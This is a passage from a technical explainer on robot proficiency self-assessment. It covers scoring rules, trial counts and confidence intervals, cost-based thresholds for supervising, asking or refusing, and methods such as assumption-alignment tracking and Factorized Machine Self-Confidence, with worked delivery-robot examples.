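where F_k is the forecast probability of grade k or lower, and O_k is 1 if the actual grade was k or lower and 0 otherwise. Here every O_k is 0, because the package earned a 4. The first robot's F values are 0, 0 and 0.5, so its score is 0.25 / 3 = 0.083. The second robot's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and its score is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

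*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the ranked probability score as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. Each term is the Brier score for one pass-or-fail question. For the delivery grades, the questions are whether the package arrives at all, within 30 minutes, and within 25 minutes. With only two grades, there is one question, so the two scores are the same. The ranked probability score is also strictly proper, so a robot cannot expect to gain by moving its forecast away from what it believes and toward a middle grade. But like the mean grade, it gives every boundary between grades equal weight.

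For times and other measured amounts, the continuous version of the Brier score adds up the Brier scores for every possible limit, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation of the scoringrules package. If the robot states a single time, its score is the number of minutes by which it was wrong. Robot A from the earlier comparison takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 32 minutes otherwise. On average, it would score 1.2 minutes by always stating 20, 2.2 by always stating its mean of 21.2, and 1.08 by stating both times with their correct probabilities.

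### Agreeing on what happened

All these scores depend on somebody knowing how the task ended. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three of its authors watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of them judged this a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends writing down the criteria beforehand, in enough detail to cover such a case, and having someone who didn't write them do the evaluation.

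For grades, evaluators set out such criteria in a rubric. In *FLORA* (2026), a rubric lists the steps of a task in order, with two to five labelled score levels for each step, and the human grader must choose one level per step. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) breaks each task into yes-or-no milestones, such as whether the robot grasped the apple, and scores the share completed. Its evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot, which helps prevent a consistent bias toward one policy. Running more trials reduces random grading errors but not that bias.

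A separate group of people checked about 27 percent of the study's nearly 2,700 real-world runs. They found discrepancies in 2.31 percent of the success judgements and 6.25 percent of the rubric answers. The rubric gave more detailed information but had more frequent errors, although one wrong milestone changes a run's score by only a fraction.

Percentages of agreement have the same weakness as accuracy, because two raters who nearly always answer "yes" will agree most of the time by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Disagreement on 6.25 percent of rubric answers gives a high kappa of 0.88 if half of the answers are "yes", but only 0.34 if 95 percent are. For ordered grades, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement of three grades more than a disagreement of one.

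### How many trials each claim needs

One late package refutes the claim that a robot always delivers in time, but not the claim that it has a 90 percent chance of doing so. A robot with exactly that chance has an 88 percent chance of being late at least once in 20 deliveries. A single failure also cannot refute a "yes" at θ = 0.8.

Evaluators usually express what a success rate can establish as a confidence interval. For k successes in n trials, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

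[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

In an evaluation by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy placed an energy bar on a tray in 14 out of 20 runs. The interval for its success rate runs from 0.48 to 0.85. This is enough to reject a claimed rate of 90 percent, but not to tell whether the policy works half of the time or five times out of six.

An agent that succeeds in every trial of a short test may still have a true success rate well below 100 percent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 72 to 100 percent for ten successes in ten trials. *Physical AI* (2026) uses an exact method and reports a lower limit of 83.2 percent for 20 successes in 20 trials. By the same method, it takes 36 successes in a row to raise the lower limit above 90 percent, and 368 to raise it above 99 percent.

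These intervals assume independent trials in unchanged conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed all eight runs from the same positions.

Testing a set of probability scores takes more data than testing one success rate, because the evaluator has to check each stated value separately. If a robot states 0.9 for tasks whose true success rate is 0.8, an evaluator needs about 86 such tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The precision of an AUROC estimate depends heavily on how many cases there are of the rarer result. E's 100 deliveries include only ten failures, so its AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.08.

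Comparing two agents can take even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from 0.7 requires about 356 trials per policy, at the same significance level and chance of detection. Robot manipulation studies often run only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success*.

A record of how each run failed can be informative even when the success rates are too close to rank. The policy that placed the energy bar in 14 of 20 runs did so only once more than its rival. In six of its seven failures, the rival failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The first policy picked up the bar in all 20 runs, and in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. If the two policies were equally good at holding the bar, a difference this large would arise only about 2 percent of the time. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results,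 so it deserves less weight than that figure suggests, but it gives the developers a specific difference to work on.

### What a pass mark costs

Using a pass mark to turn a graded result into a yes or no loses some statistical information. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the loss for a measure that follows a bell curve and is correlated with another variable, such as a robot's battery charge. Splitting the measure at its mean reduces the correlation to 0.798 of its original value and the share of variance explained to 0.637 of its original value (the abstract misprints this as .647). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs 84 cases with the full measure and 133 after the split.

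The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. If the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, where 84 percent of runs pass or 84 percent fail, only 43.9 percent of the explained variance remains and the researcher needs about 130 percent more cases. Success rates are therefore least efficient for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Cohen adds that the losses may be somewhat smaller in real data, which never follow a bell curve exactly.

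Robot evaluations show losses of a similar size. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* compares policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with policies trained on that task alone. On five difficult real-world tasks, the pretrained policy was better by a statistically significant margin on two when measured by success rate and on four when measured by rubric score. In simulation with altered lighting and other changes, the difference between the policies was significant on one task out of five by success rate and on four by rubric score. However, the study used a stricter statistical test for success rates, which probably explains part of the gap between the two measures.

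*Beyond Binary Success* reanalyses runs from this study, and one of its tests accepts both binary and partial-credit scores. In simulation, that test used 1,510 of a possible 2,000 runs with binary scores and 604 with partial credit, a saving of 60 percent. On real robots, it used 426 of a possible 500 runs with binary scores and 260 with partial credit, a saving of 39 percent. The choice of test cannot explain these savings, because the test was the same. On two real-world tasks, cutting an apple and clearing litter, 50 runs per policy were too few to separate the success rates, but 36 or fewer were enough to separate the policies with partial credit.

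More progress does not always mean more success, though, so an evaluator who wants to know which of two policies succeeds more often has to count completed tasks. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one pancake-making policy that flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the task in only four. Another flipped it in 16 out of 17 runs and completed the task in 11.

Errors in grades can also cancel their advantage over a yes or no. Cohen treats measurement error as a separate loss that weakens both a grade and any yes or no derived from it, so cutting a noisy grade in two adds a further loss. But a yes or no measured separately may be more accurate than the grade. For example, a time stamp shows whether a package met the time limit, while a grade for careful handling depends on someone's opinion.

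Suppose yes-or-no results and grades are both meant to reflect the same underlying quality. The reliability of the grades is the share of their variance that comes from real differences rather than rater error. By Cohen's formula, if about half of the runs pass, an error-free yes or no is more informative than the grades when their reliability is below 0.64. If 84 percent pass, that threshold drops to 0.44.

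## Which decisions each form can support

Suppose an operator can pay somebody to watch a delivery robot. Supervision costs c and always prevents a failure that would otherwise cost L. If the robot's chance of success is p, leaving it alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Supervision is cheaper when (1 − p)L > c, or

1 − p > c/L.

Suppose supervising the robot means a loss of c = 5, and the robot succeeds unsupervised with probability p = 0.9. A user who would lose 20 from a failure should leave it unsupervised, because the expected loss is 2. A user who would lose 100 should supervise, because the expected loss is 10. If the robot reports only whether p reaches the threshold θ = 0.8, it tells both users that it is proficient. If both then leave it unsupervised, the first has chosen correctly, but the second has an expected loss of 10 instead of 5.

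People can use the same rule to decide when to prepare for bad weather. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1.

Each user in effect has a personal assertion threshold of 1 − c/L, which is 0.75 for the first user and 0.95 for the second. A θ of 0.8 matches neither, though the first user loses little from the difference. At p = 0.78, for example, a "no" would lead that user to spend 5 on supervision to avoid an expected loss of 4.4.

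The rule also assumes that the supervisor catches every failure. If the supervisor catches only a share s of failures, supervision is worthwhile when s(1 − p)L > c. With s = 0.5, the second user would spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and so has no reason to prefer either choice.

### What a richer report is worth

The second user doesn't have to take every "yes" at face value. Suppose the robot answers "yes" to 100 tasks. Half of them have a 0.99 chance of success and the other half 0.85, so all of them are above θ = 0.8. The second user's average cost depends on what the robot reports and how much the user knows about its record:

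| What the second user does (L = 100) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Trusts every "yes" and never supervises | 8 |
| Knows that 8 percent of these tasks fail, and always supervises | 5 |
| Sees each probability and supervises only the 0.85 tasks | 3 |

The probabilities therefore save this user 2 per task compared with the best use of "yes". They save the first user nothing, because with L = 20 the expected losses are 0.2 and 3, both less than the cost of supervision, so the first user leaves the robot unsupervised whichever report it gives.

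The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general result about such comparisons. To an ideal decision-maker, a report computed from a richer one cannot be worth more than the richer one, because anyone who has the richer report can compute the other and act on it. This holds even if the computation adds random noise. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) calls such a transformation garbling, and notes that it can lower but never raise the expected benefit in a decision.

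Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it makes possible all the expected losses that the other does. He proved that a source is more informative in this sense if its results, with or without added noise, can reproduce the other's. For problems with two possible states of the world, he also proved the converse, that a more informative source can always reproduce the other's results in this way. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and removes the restriction to finite outcomes.

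A yes or no can be computed from the probability p, and p can be computed from the full outcome distribution. So the distribution is worth at least as much as p, and p is worth at least as much as the yes or no. Blackwell's result doesn't rank p against the mean grade, because neither can be computed from the other. The probability p is the better report when all that matters is whether the package meets the time limit, and the mean grade is better when every step up in grade is worth the same amount.

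Lall (2011) points out in the lecture slides *Classification* that telling a patient he has a 20.8 percent chance of cancer is more informative than telling him he does not have it. Suppose the burden of a follow-up test is a tenth of the harm it would prevent. By the rule above, this patient should have the test, but he probably won't if he hears only "no cancer".

According to the Australian weather research body CAWCR, a forecast's relative value is highest for users whose c/L equals the overall frequency of the event. Without a forecast, these users do equally well by always taking precautions or never taking them. In the example above, 8 percent of tasks fail, so the second user's c/L of 0.05 is near that frequency and the first user's 0.25 is far from it.

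### Costs that Blackwell's result leaves out

Unlike an ideal decision-maker, real operators take time to read reports and can make mistakes. Someone watching ten robots may be able to notice a red light but not to compare ten probabilities with ten values of c/L. If the time the second user spends reading and using the probabilities is worth more than 2 per task, that user does better with a plain "yes" and constant supervision.

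A richer report can also take more computation to produce. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a robot gate that queries its language model eleven times to estimate probabilities, while asking the model directly for a decision takes one query. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how often they change what the robot does and how much each change improves the outcome.

Misreading the probabilities can also cancel their advantage. Suppose the second user misreads a share m of the 0.85 reports as safe and leaves the robot unsupervised. Each mistake raises the expected cost of a task from 5 to 15, and half of the tasks get a 0.85 report, so the average cost per task is 3 + 5m. Once m exceeds 0.4, the user would do better to ignore the probabilities and supervise every task.

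A yes or no can also be more useful than a wrong probability. Robot E, from the discussion of calibration, correctly stated a probability of 0.95 for 80 packages and 0.7 for the other 20. The first user does best by supervising only the 20 riskier packages, at an average cost of 1.8 per package over all 100. E's yes-or-no answers at θ = 0.8 lead to the same choices. Robot F stated half of each probability, and a user who believed F's numbers would supervise every package, at a cost of 5 per package. Blackwell's result doesn't cover this user, because it assumes a user who knows how the report relates to the facts and can correct F's numbers.

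Finally, the supervision rule describes what users should do, not what they actually do. Roulston and Smith draw this distinction for weather warnings in *The boy who cried wolf*, and add a compliance rate q, the probability that a user who gets a warning acts on it. With q = 0.6, the second user's expected cost at p = 0.9 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, even if the warning is sound.

### Acting, asking and refusing

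Many robots have a third option, which is to ask a person before going ahead. Suppose a delivery company has these losses:

| | Robot would succeed | Robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 100 |
| Ask the operator | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse the job | 20 | 0 |

Asking costs 5 in the operator's time and always leads to the right decision. Refusing gives up a fee of 20 that the robot could have earned. At p = 0.9, the expected losses are 10 for acting, 5 for asking and 18 for refusing, so the robot should ask.

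For the general rule, write a₁, q₁ and r₁ for the losses from acting, asking and refusing when the robot would succeed, and a₀, q₀ and r₀ for the losses when it would fail. Acting is at least as good as asking when

p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀ ≤ p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀.

Moving the terms with (1 − p) to one side gives (1 − p)(a₀ − q₀) ≤ p(q₁ − a₁), so the robot should act when p is at least

α = (a₀ − q₀) / [(a₀ − q₀) + (q₁ − a₁)].

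The same comparison between asking and refusing shows that the robot should refuse when p is at most

β = (q₀ − r₀) / [(q₀ − r₀) + (r₁ − q₁)].

The robot should ask if its probability of success is between β and α. Y. Y. Yao developed this three-way decision rule for rough sets, a method of classifying objects from incomplete information. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as tolerances for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. The rule applies only if acting is the best choice when the robot would succeed, refusing is the best choice when it would fail, and α is greater than β.

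For the delivery company, α = 95/100 = 0.95 and β = 5/20 = 0.25. The cost of a failed attempt, a₀, appears only in α, so raising it from 100 to 500 raises α to 0.99 and leaves β at 0.25. The robot then asks more often but doesn't refuse more often. Derner finds the same pattern for a robot that may receive unsafe instructions.

The band between the thresholds narrows as the loss from asking a question increases. If that loss is more than about 16.7, asking is never the best choice, and the company needs only one threshold, p = 0.83, at which acting and refusing have equal expected losses.

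The cost of asking has to include the expected cost of the operator's wrong answers. If the operator wrongly approves one in twenty of the tasks that will fail, asking about such a task costs 5 plus an expected 5 for the failure, so q₀ is 10. This lowers α only slightly, to 0.947, but raises β to 0.4, so the robot should now refuse some tasks that it would previously have asked about.

### The reject option

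In 1970, Chow analysed a forerunner of Yao's rule called the reject option, which lets a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, decline to answer instead of guessing. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. The classifier gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise declines. With c = 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 80 percent.

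With two classes, Chow's rule is a special case of Yao's. "Act" becomes answering "yes", "refuse" becomes answering "no", and either wrong answer has a loss of 1. Yao's formulas then give α = 1 − c and β = c. The middle band exists only if c is below 0.5, because a coin toss is right half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5. Yao's formulas can also weight the two errors differently, which is necessary if a robot losing a package is worse than it turning down a job.

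Both rules depend on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends a method by Tortorella for probabilities estimated from data. This method sets the threshold from the costs and the classifier's observed hit and false-alarm rates, so the scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. For robot F, past deliveries would put the threshold between 0.35 and 0.475, and the first user's cost would fall from 5 back to 1.8.

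### When equal probabilities call for different actions

Suppose two robots each have a 90 percent chance of delivering a package on time. Like robots A and B earlier, one fails by arriving two minutes late and the other by losing the package. If a delay costs 10 and a lost package costs 200, the expected cost of leaving the robot unsupervised is 1 for the first and 20 for the second. If supervision costs 5, the operator should supervise only the second, even though both robots report 0.9.

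The supervision rule still works if L is replaced by a separate loss for each kind of failure. The operator then supervises when

Σ P(k)·L_k > c,

where P(k) is the probability of outcome k and L_k is what supervision would save if that outcome occurred. A probability for each grade is enough to calculate this, provided that all outcomes with the same grade cost about the same.

Derner gives an example of a robot deciding how to respond to an instruction. It should refuse both infeasible and unsafe instructions, but carrying out an infeasible one has a loss of 3 and carrying out an unsafe one has a loss of 20. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear or infeasible and 2 if it is unsafe. Suppose an instruction has a 90 percent chance of being clear and a 10 percent chance of being infeasible. The expected loss is 0.3 for acting and 1 for asking, so the robot should act. If the instruction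 instead has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for acting and 1.1 for asking, so the robot should ask. A single probability that the robot should refuse would be 10 percent in both cases.

Some decisions require choosing an amount rather than an action. Suppose the company has to quote a delivery time. Each extra minute in the quote lowers the price by 1, and each minute of delay beyond the quote costs 5 in compensation. Adding a minute raises expected profit as long as the probability of arriving later than the quoted time is above 0.2. The best quote is therefore the shortest time that the robot meets with a probability of at least 0.8.

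For robot A, that time is 20 minutes. Quoting it costs 20 in price and an expected 6 in compensation, a total of 26. Quoting A's mean of 21.2 minutes costs 26.6. The difference is small here, but the mean isn't tied to the decision, and it would be the wrong quote for any company whose compensation was high enough. A probability of meeting a 30-minute limit wouldn't help the company choose a quote either.

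### When a yes or no is enough

A binary assertion supports a decision as well as a probability does if one user has two possible actions and known costs, and the robot uses that user's threshold. The second user should supervise whenever p is below 0.95, so if the robot answers "yes" at 0.95 and above, knowing the exact probability wouldn't change what the user does. Charoenphakdee and colleagues make the same argument about Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, a classifier that knows the probability of "yes" is above 0.8 should answer "yes", and learning whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 wouldn't change the answer.

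Two yes-or-no answers are enough to choose between acting, asking and refusing. The company needs to know only whether p is at least 0.95 and, if not, whether it is above 0.25. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to train classifiers that can decline to answer without estimating probabilities, which is useful because the probabilities from large neural networks are often unreliable.

Yes-or-no answers require the cost of a failure to be the same for every task, unless the robot has data on how it varies. For packages of different value, θ would have to be set to 1 − 5/L for each one. The costs also have to stay the same over time. If they change, an operator can use stored probabilities to work out every past and future decision under the new costs, but a robot that stored only yes-or-no answers has to assess the tasks again.

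Even when the losses are known, a yes or no is not enough if decisions affect each other. An operator with ten robots and one supervisor needs to find the robot with the highest (1 − p)L, which ten "yes" answers can't identify. Yes or no answers also don't support a plan in which one robot hands the package to another. If both robots answer "yes" at θ = 0.8 and their failures are independent, the chance that both succeed could be anything from 0.64 to 1. If each instead reports a probability of 0.9, the planner can calculate that the chance is 0.81.

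### What users and designers need to know

A user decides what to do with the robot as it is, while its designer decides what to change. Suppose a new version raises the robot's probability of success, p, from 0.8 to 0.9. A user who needs p to be at least 0.95 before leaving the robot unsupervised should supervise both versions, so the upgrade saves that user no supervision. A yes-or-no assessment at that threshold would be "no" for both versions. The designer still wants to know that the failure rate has halved, and can use the same change on the next version.

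Partial progress can matter to a designer even when no run succeeds. If one version of an agent stops after two of six stages and the next stops after five, both have a success rate of zero, and a user should not give the job to either. But the designer learns that the first five stages now work and that the remaining fault is probably in the sixth. An operator who has to rescue a stuck robot also needs to know where it stopped.

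Designers also need to know why a robot predicts that it will fail. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't correctly capture how its inputs relate to the answer, either because the inputs don't determine the answer or because the model is too simple. In novelty rejection, the case differs too much from the model's training data, for example because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed.

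A delivery robot might have a low probability of success at a crossing because the waiting time depends on traffic that its sensors can't detect. More runs there would measure the variation more precisely but wouldn't make any single delivery more predictable. The robot would need another sensor or a different route. It might also have a low probability of success on its first day of snow, in which case runs in snow could help. An operator might sensibly ask or refuse in both cases, but the designer can't tell from the low probability alone which remedy to try.

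The same difference affects how designers combine detectors. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model with one detector for ambiguity and another for novelty can decline whenever either gives a warning, if nobody needs to know why. If both detectors can react to the same case, finding the true reason takes more work, such as running them in a chosen order. A detector that screens cases before they reach the model makes the reason for declining clearer than one built into the model, but it can't learn from the model's mistakes.

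Designers can estimate p, but they usually don't know how much each user will lose if the robot fails. A designer who builds a fixed θ into the robot therefore sets one value of c/L for everyone who relies on its answers. Derner avoids this by keeping the robot's probability estimates separate from a table of losses, which the operator can set and change without retraining or refitting anything.

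## Experiments with robots that assess themselves

The method that Cao and colleagues call assumption-alignment tracking first forecasts how long a task will take. It then uses the time limit described earlier to estimate how likely the robot is to finish in time, and the assertion threshold θ, also described earlier, to turn that probability into a yes or no. It therefore yields all three forms of assessment from the same data.

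### How assumption-alignment tracking works

Every algorithm that controls a robot relies on assumptions. One of the robots in the study has to drive to its charger in a simulated maze. It uses one algorithm to draw a map from an overhead camera image, a second to plan a path and a third to drive the wheels. The mapping works only if the robot is blue, the charger is red and nothing else in the image has those colours. The planning works only if the obstacles stay still, and the driving works only if the robot goes straight when it moves forward.

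For nearly every assumption, the designers write a short program called an alignment checker, which uses the robot's observations to measure how well the assumption holds. They add a few progress checkers, which track measures such as the average speed so far and the share of the distance covered, to catch problems that the alignment checkers miss. Alignment readings can be noisy, so the robot smooths each one by adding 0.7 times the latest reading to 0.3 times the previous smoothed value.

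The robot then compares its readings with those from past runs, including runs in which some assumptions were false. For a moment t in a past run that took T in total, the records contain the checker values and the ratio

η = (T − t) / R,

where R is the remaining time the planner expected if every assumption held. An η of 2 means that the rest of the run took twice as long as planned.

To assess a new run, the robot finds the k past moments whose checker values are most like its current ones. If the new run has lasted t so far and the planner expects it to need R more, each of these neighbours gives a forecast of the total time:

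t + R·η.

Closer neighbours get more weight. In the maze study, a neighbour at distance d has a raw weight of max(0, 5 − d) + 0.5, where d is a weighted sum of the differences between the two sets of checker values. Dividing the raw weights by their total makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a delivery robot has been driving for 10 minutes, its planner expects 12 more, and k is 5:

| Distance d | Raw weight | Weight | η | Forecast total time | Within 30 minutes? |
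|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.250 | 1 | 22 minutes | yes |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.225 | 1.5 | 28 minutes | yes |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.200 | 1.25 | 25 minutes | yes |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.175 | 2 | 34 minutes | no |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.150 | 1.125 | 23.5 minutes | yes |

The forecast times and their weights form an outcome distribution whose mean (26.3 minutes) or median (25 minutes) can serve as a quality level. The weights of the four forecasts within the limit add up to a probability score of 0.825. The binary assertion is "yes" if θ is 0.8 and "no" if θ is 0.95. If the customer shortens the limit to 25 minutes, the probability score from the same table falls to 0.6.

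The calculation has a weakness, because the robot always finds five nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If all the distances in the table were ten times as large, nothing in the robot's past would closely resemble its current situation. Every raw weight would then be 0.5, and the robot would still report a probability of 0.8.

### Three case studies

In the maze study, the researchers combined a camera fault (noise or distortion) with a wheel fault (a change in speed or a drift to one side). They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, used two mazes for training and tested the predictions in the other two. Runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in the four mazes.

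Another simulated robot moved through a grid in which each step could go in the wrong direction. It had to reach a goal within a set number of steps and without too many collisions. The robot planned its route for an assumed grid, which could differ from the real one in its walls, permitted moves, step reliability or rewards. In the training runs, the assumed grid was either correct or wrong in one respect. In the test runs it was wrong in two, which made the test fairly demanding because the robot had to generalise from mild errors to worse ones.

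The last study used a real Sawyer robot arm, which had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. There were 30 training runs and 30 test runs. In each set, ten runs had normal conditions and twenty had altered camera settings, which could make the robot miss blocks or confuse their colours.

In all three studies, the average predicted probability of success was much lower in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, and the difference appeared early. Halfway through the allotted time, the AUROC was high in every study. It rose sooner in the mazes and the block task, where a camera showed the whole scene and the checkers could detect problems before they affected the robot's behaviour. The robot in the grid could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could tell that its assumptions were wrong. Alignment checkers were better than progress checkers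 at separating successes from failures early in a run.

These results concern discrimination, and a later paper from the group found that the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The forecast times also weren't scored, so the case studies don't show how far an operator could trust an estimate such as "26 minutes".

### Changes in the middle of a task

Conditions stayed the same throughout those runs. In six further runs, Cao and colleagues changed the conditions partway through and compared predictions from alignment checkers alone, progress checkers alone and both together.

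In one maze run, the robot drove normally for 60 seconds before researchers added camera noise, and it failed to arrive in time. The prediction from alignment checkers fell immediately, but the prediction from progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then. In another run, the camera was poor for the first 60 seconds and then worked normally. The alignment checkers again responded almost at once, while the progress checkers were slow to predict that the robot would succeed.

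The method failed when the researchers simulated motor damage that made the robot drive in circles. They set its sideways bias to −4.5, while the training runs had covered only values from −2 to 2. The checkers detected the violated assumptions, but the robot kept predicting success for a substantial time before its estimate began to fall. The nearest past moments probably came from runs with milder drift, in which the robot could still reach the charger.

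More training data could fix this failure, but collecting it means running robots in conditions they can't handle. Cao, Crandall and colleagues note in *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (2023) that such data is difficult and often impossible to obtain. They instead use checker data from safe experiments to detect anomalies.

In the grid, missing checkers caused a different problem. When new walls appeared at step 15, an alignment checker detected them at step 16, but the prediction fell for only two steps because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From step 29 the robot repeatedly hit a wall. No alignment checker covered collisions, so the alignment-only prediction didn't reflect them until step 36. The prediction from a progress checker that counted collisions fell much sooner, and combining both kinds of checker gave the best forecast.

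The robot arm responded quickly when the researchers altered its camera settings, a change the training data had covered. In its other test, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it, and stopped after 60 seconds. The checker for moving objects didn't work properly, so the alignment-only forecast stayed at success throughout, while the progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. The alignment-only forecast turned out to be right, but only because the person stopped interfering and the arm could then finish in time. A score based on the final result would still favour that forecast.

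### The cost of writing checkers

Making the maze robot assess itself took over 2,700 lines of code, while making it drive to the charger took about 1,100. Cao and colleagues say lines of code are an imperfect measure of effort, but that the work felt similarly lopsided. A team with limited time may therefore have to choose between a more proficient robot and one that can better assess its proficiency.

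A smaller set of checkers can still be effective. The camera checkers alone gave high discrimination after 5 percent of the maze task, with relatively little code. But redundant checkers can also help. In one run with the arm, a slight change in the lighting set off the checkers for brightness and the state of the table. Other checkers confirmed that all the blocks were present and visible, so the robot correctly continued to predict success.

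A language model can take over some of the programming. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent a written description of a robot's body, its software and what remains unknown about it. According to the description, for example, a completed gripper movement doesn't prove that the robot is holding anything, because it has no sensor to confirm this. The agent checks each request against the description, a map of known objects and the live robot. It then either writes a program for the task or reports that the task is blocked, so its assessment is binary.

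With the description, the agent took 50 minutes to write a working program for putting a drink can on a sofa in simulation. Without it, the agent tried and failed 19 times to grasp the can before its 110 minutes ran out. Each condition had only one run, and both tasks in the study were possible for the robot, so the results are little evidence of how reliably the agent would recognise an impossible task.

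### Second-level assessment

In their work on meta-assessment, Cao and colleagues add a model that estimates whether the robot's original prediction is correct. The original, or first-level, prediction is "success" if the probability of success is above 0.5 and "failure" otherwise. The second-level model uses four facts about it:

- the average distance to the nearest neighbours, which shows how unfamiliar the situation is
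- the probability of the predicted result, such as 0.8 for "failure" when the chance of success is 0.2
- the cost so far, such as elapsed time, as a share of the predicted final cost
- the percentage of the task already completed

The distance addresses the weakness in the worked example, where unfamiliar situations barely changed the probability. The best version used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

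The study compares this model with two standard ways of recalibrating probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the stated probabilities into more accurate ones, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Like the correction for household agents described earlier, these methods never reverse the order of the probabilities, so they do not improve discrimination much.

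| | Maze AUROC | Maze ECE | Robot arm AUROC | Robot arm ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level model | 0.916 | 0.092 | 0.774 | 0.244 |
| First-level model with extra training data | 0.985 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.171 |
| Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.007 | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.918 | 0.013 | 0.774 | 0.031 |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.007 | 0.948 | 0.026 |

The arm's original probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. Any of the three corrections removed most of that error, while extra training data helped much less.

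The AUROC figures are harder to compare, because the second-level model predicts whether the forecast is correct, while all the others predict whether the task will succeed. Suppose a calibrated robot gives half of its tasks a 0.9 chance of success and the other half a 0.1 chance. Its AUROC for success is 0.9, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.5, because all of its yes-or-no forecasts have the same 0.9 chance of being correct. The maze results show a similar gap: when the second-level model used only the probability of the predicted result, its AUROC for correctness was 0.567, although the probability of success from which that input was derived had an AUROC of 0.916 for success.

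The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't measure an improvement at one task. A fairer comparison would convert the second-level estimates into probabilities of success. For example, a prediction of "failure" with a 0.8 chance of being correct would become a 0.2 chance of success. The figures are also less certain than the sample size suggests, because the test data consist of moments within runs, and all the moments in a run share the same result. The 5,612 test moments for the arm come from a dataset with only a few dozen runs.

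*VLAConf (2026)* applies Platt scaling to robots that learn to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The method learns from successful demonstrations what each phase of a task normally looks like. It uses a small set of successes and failures to convert departures from that pattern into a probability that the current run will succeed. This avoids having to list and check the learned controller's assumptions, which may be impossible to state.

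### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence relies mainly on the robot's planning model, whereas assumption-alignment tracking relies on past runs. The framework divides confidence into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning algorithm, the quality of the model, the match with what the user wants, and past experience. Israelsen and colleagues, who developed it, give detailed methods for computing the first two.

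The outcome assessment starts with many simulated runs of the task. If the results z have probability density f(z) and the standard is z*, it calculates the average amount by which results exceed the standard and the average amount by which they fall short:

U = ∫ (z − z*) f(z) dz over results above z*,

L = ∫ (z* − z) f(z) dz over results below z*.

It then converts the ratio of the two into a score from −1 to 1:

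score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k·ln(U/L))) − 1 = (U^k − L^k) / (U^k + L^k).

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around zero and is usually 1. The simulated drone discussed earlier uses a version of this formula for ranked classes.

Suppose a robot has an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5, and the standard is 0. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is 10/15, or 0.67. The robot's chance of meeting the standard is only 0.5, but its gains are much larger than its losses. In the online study in which Conlon and colleagues showed these scores to people, 0.67 would appear as "good":

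| Score | Verbal level |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | very bad |
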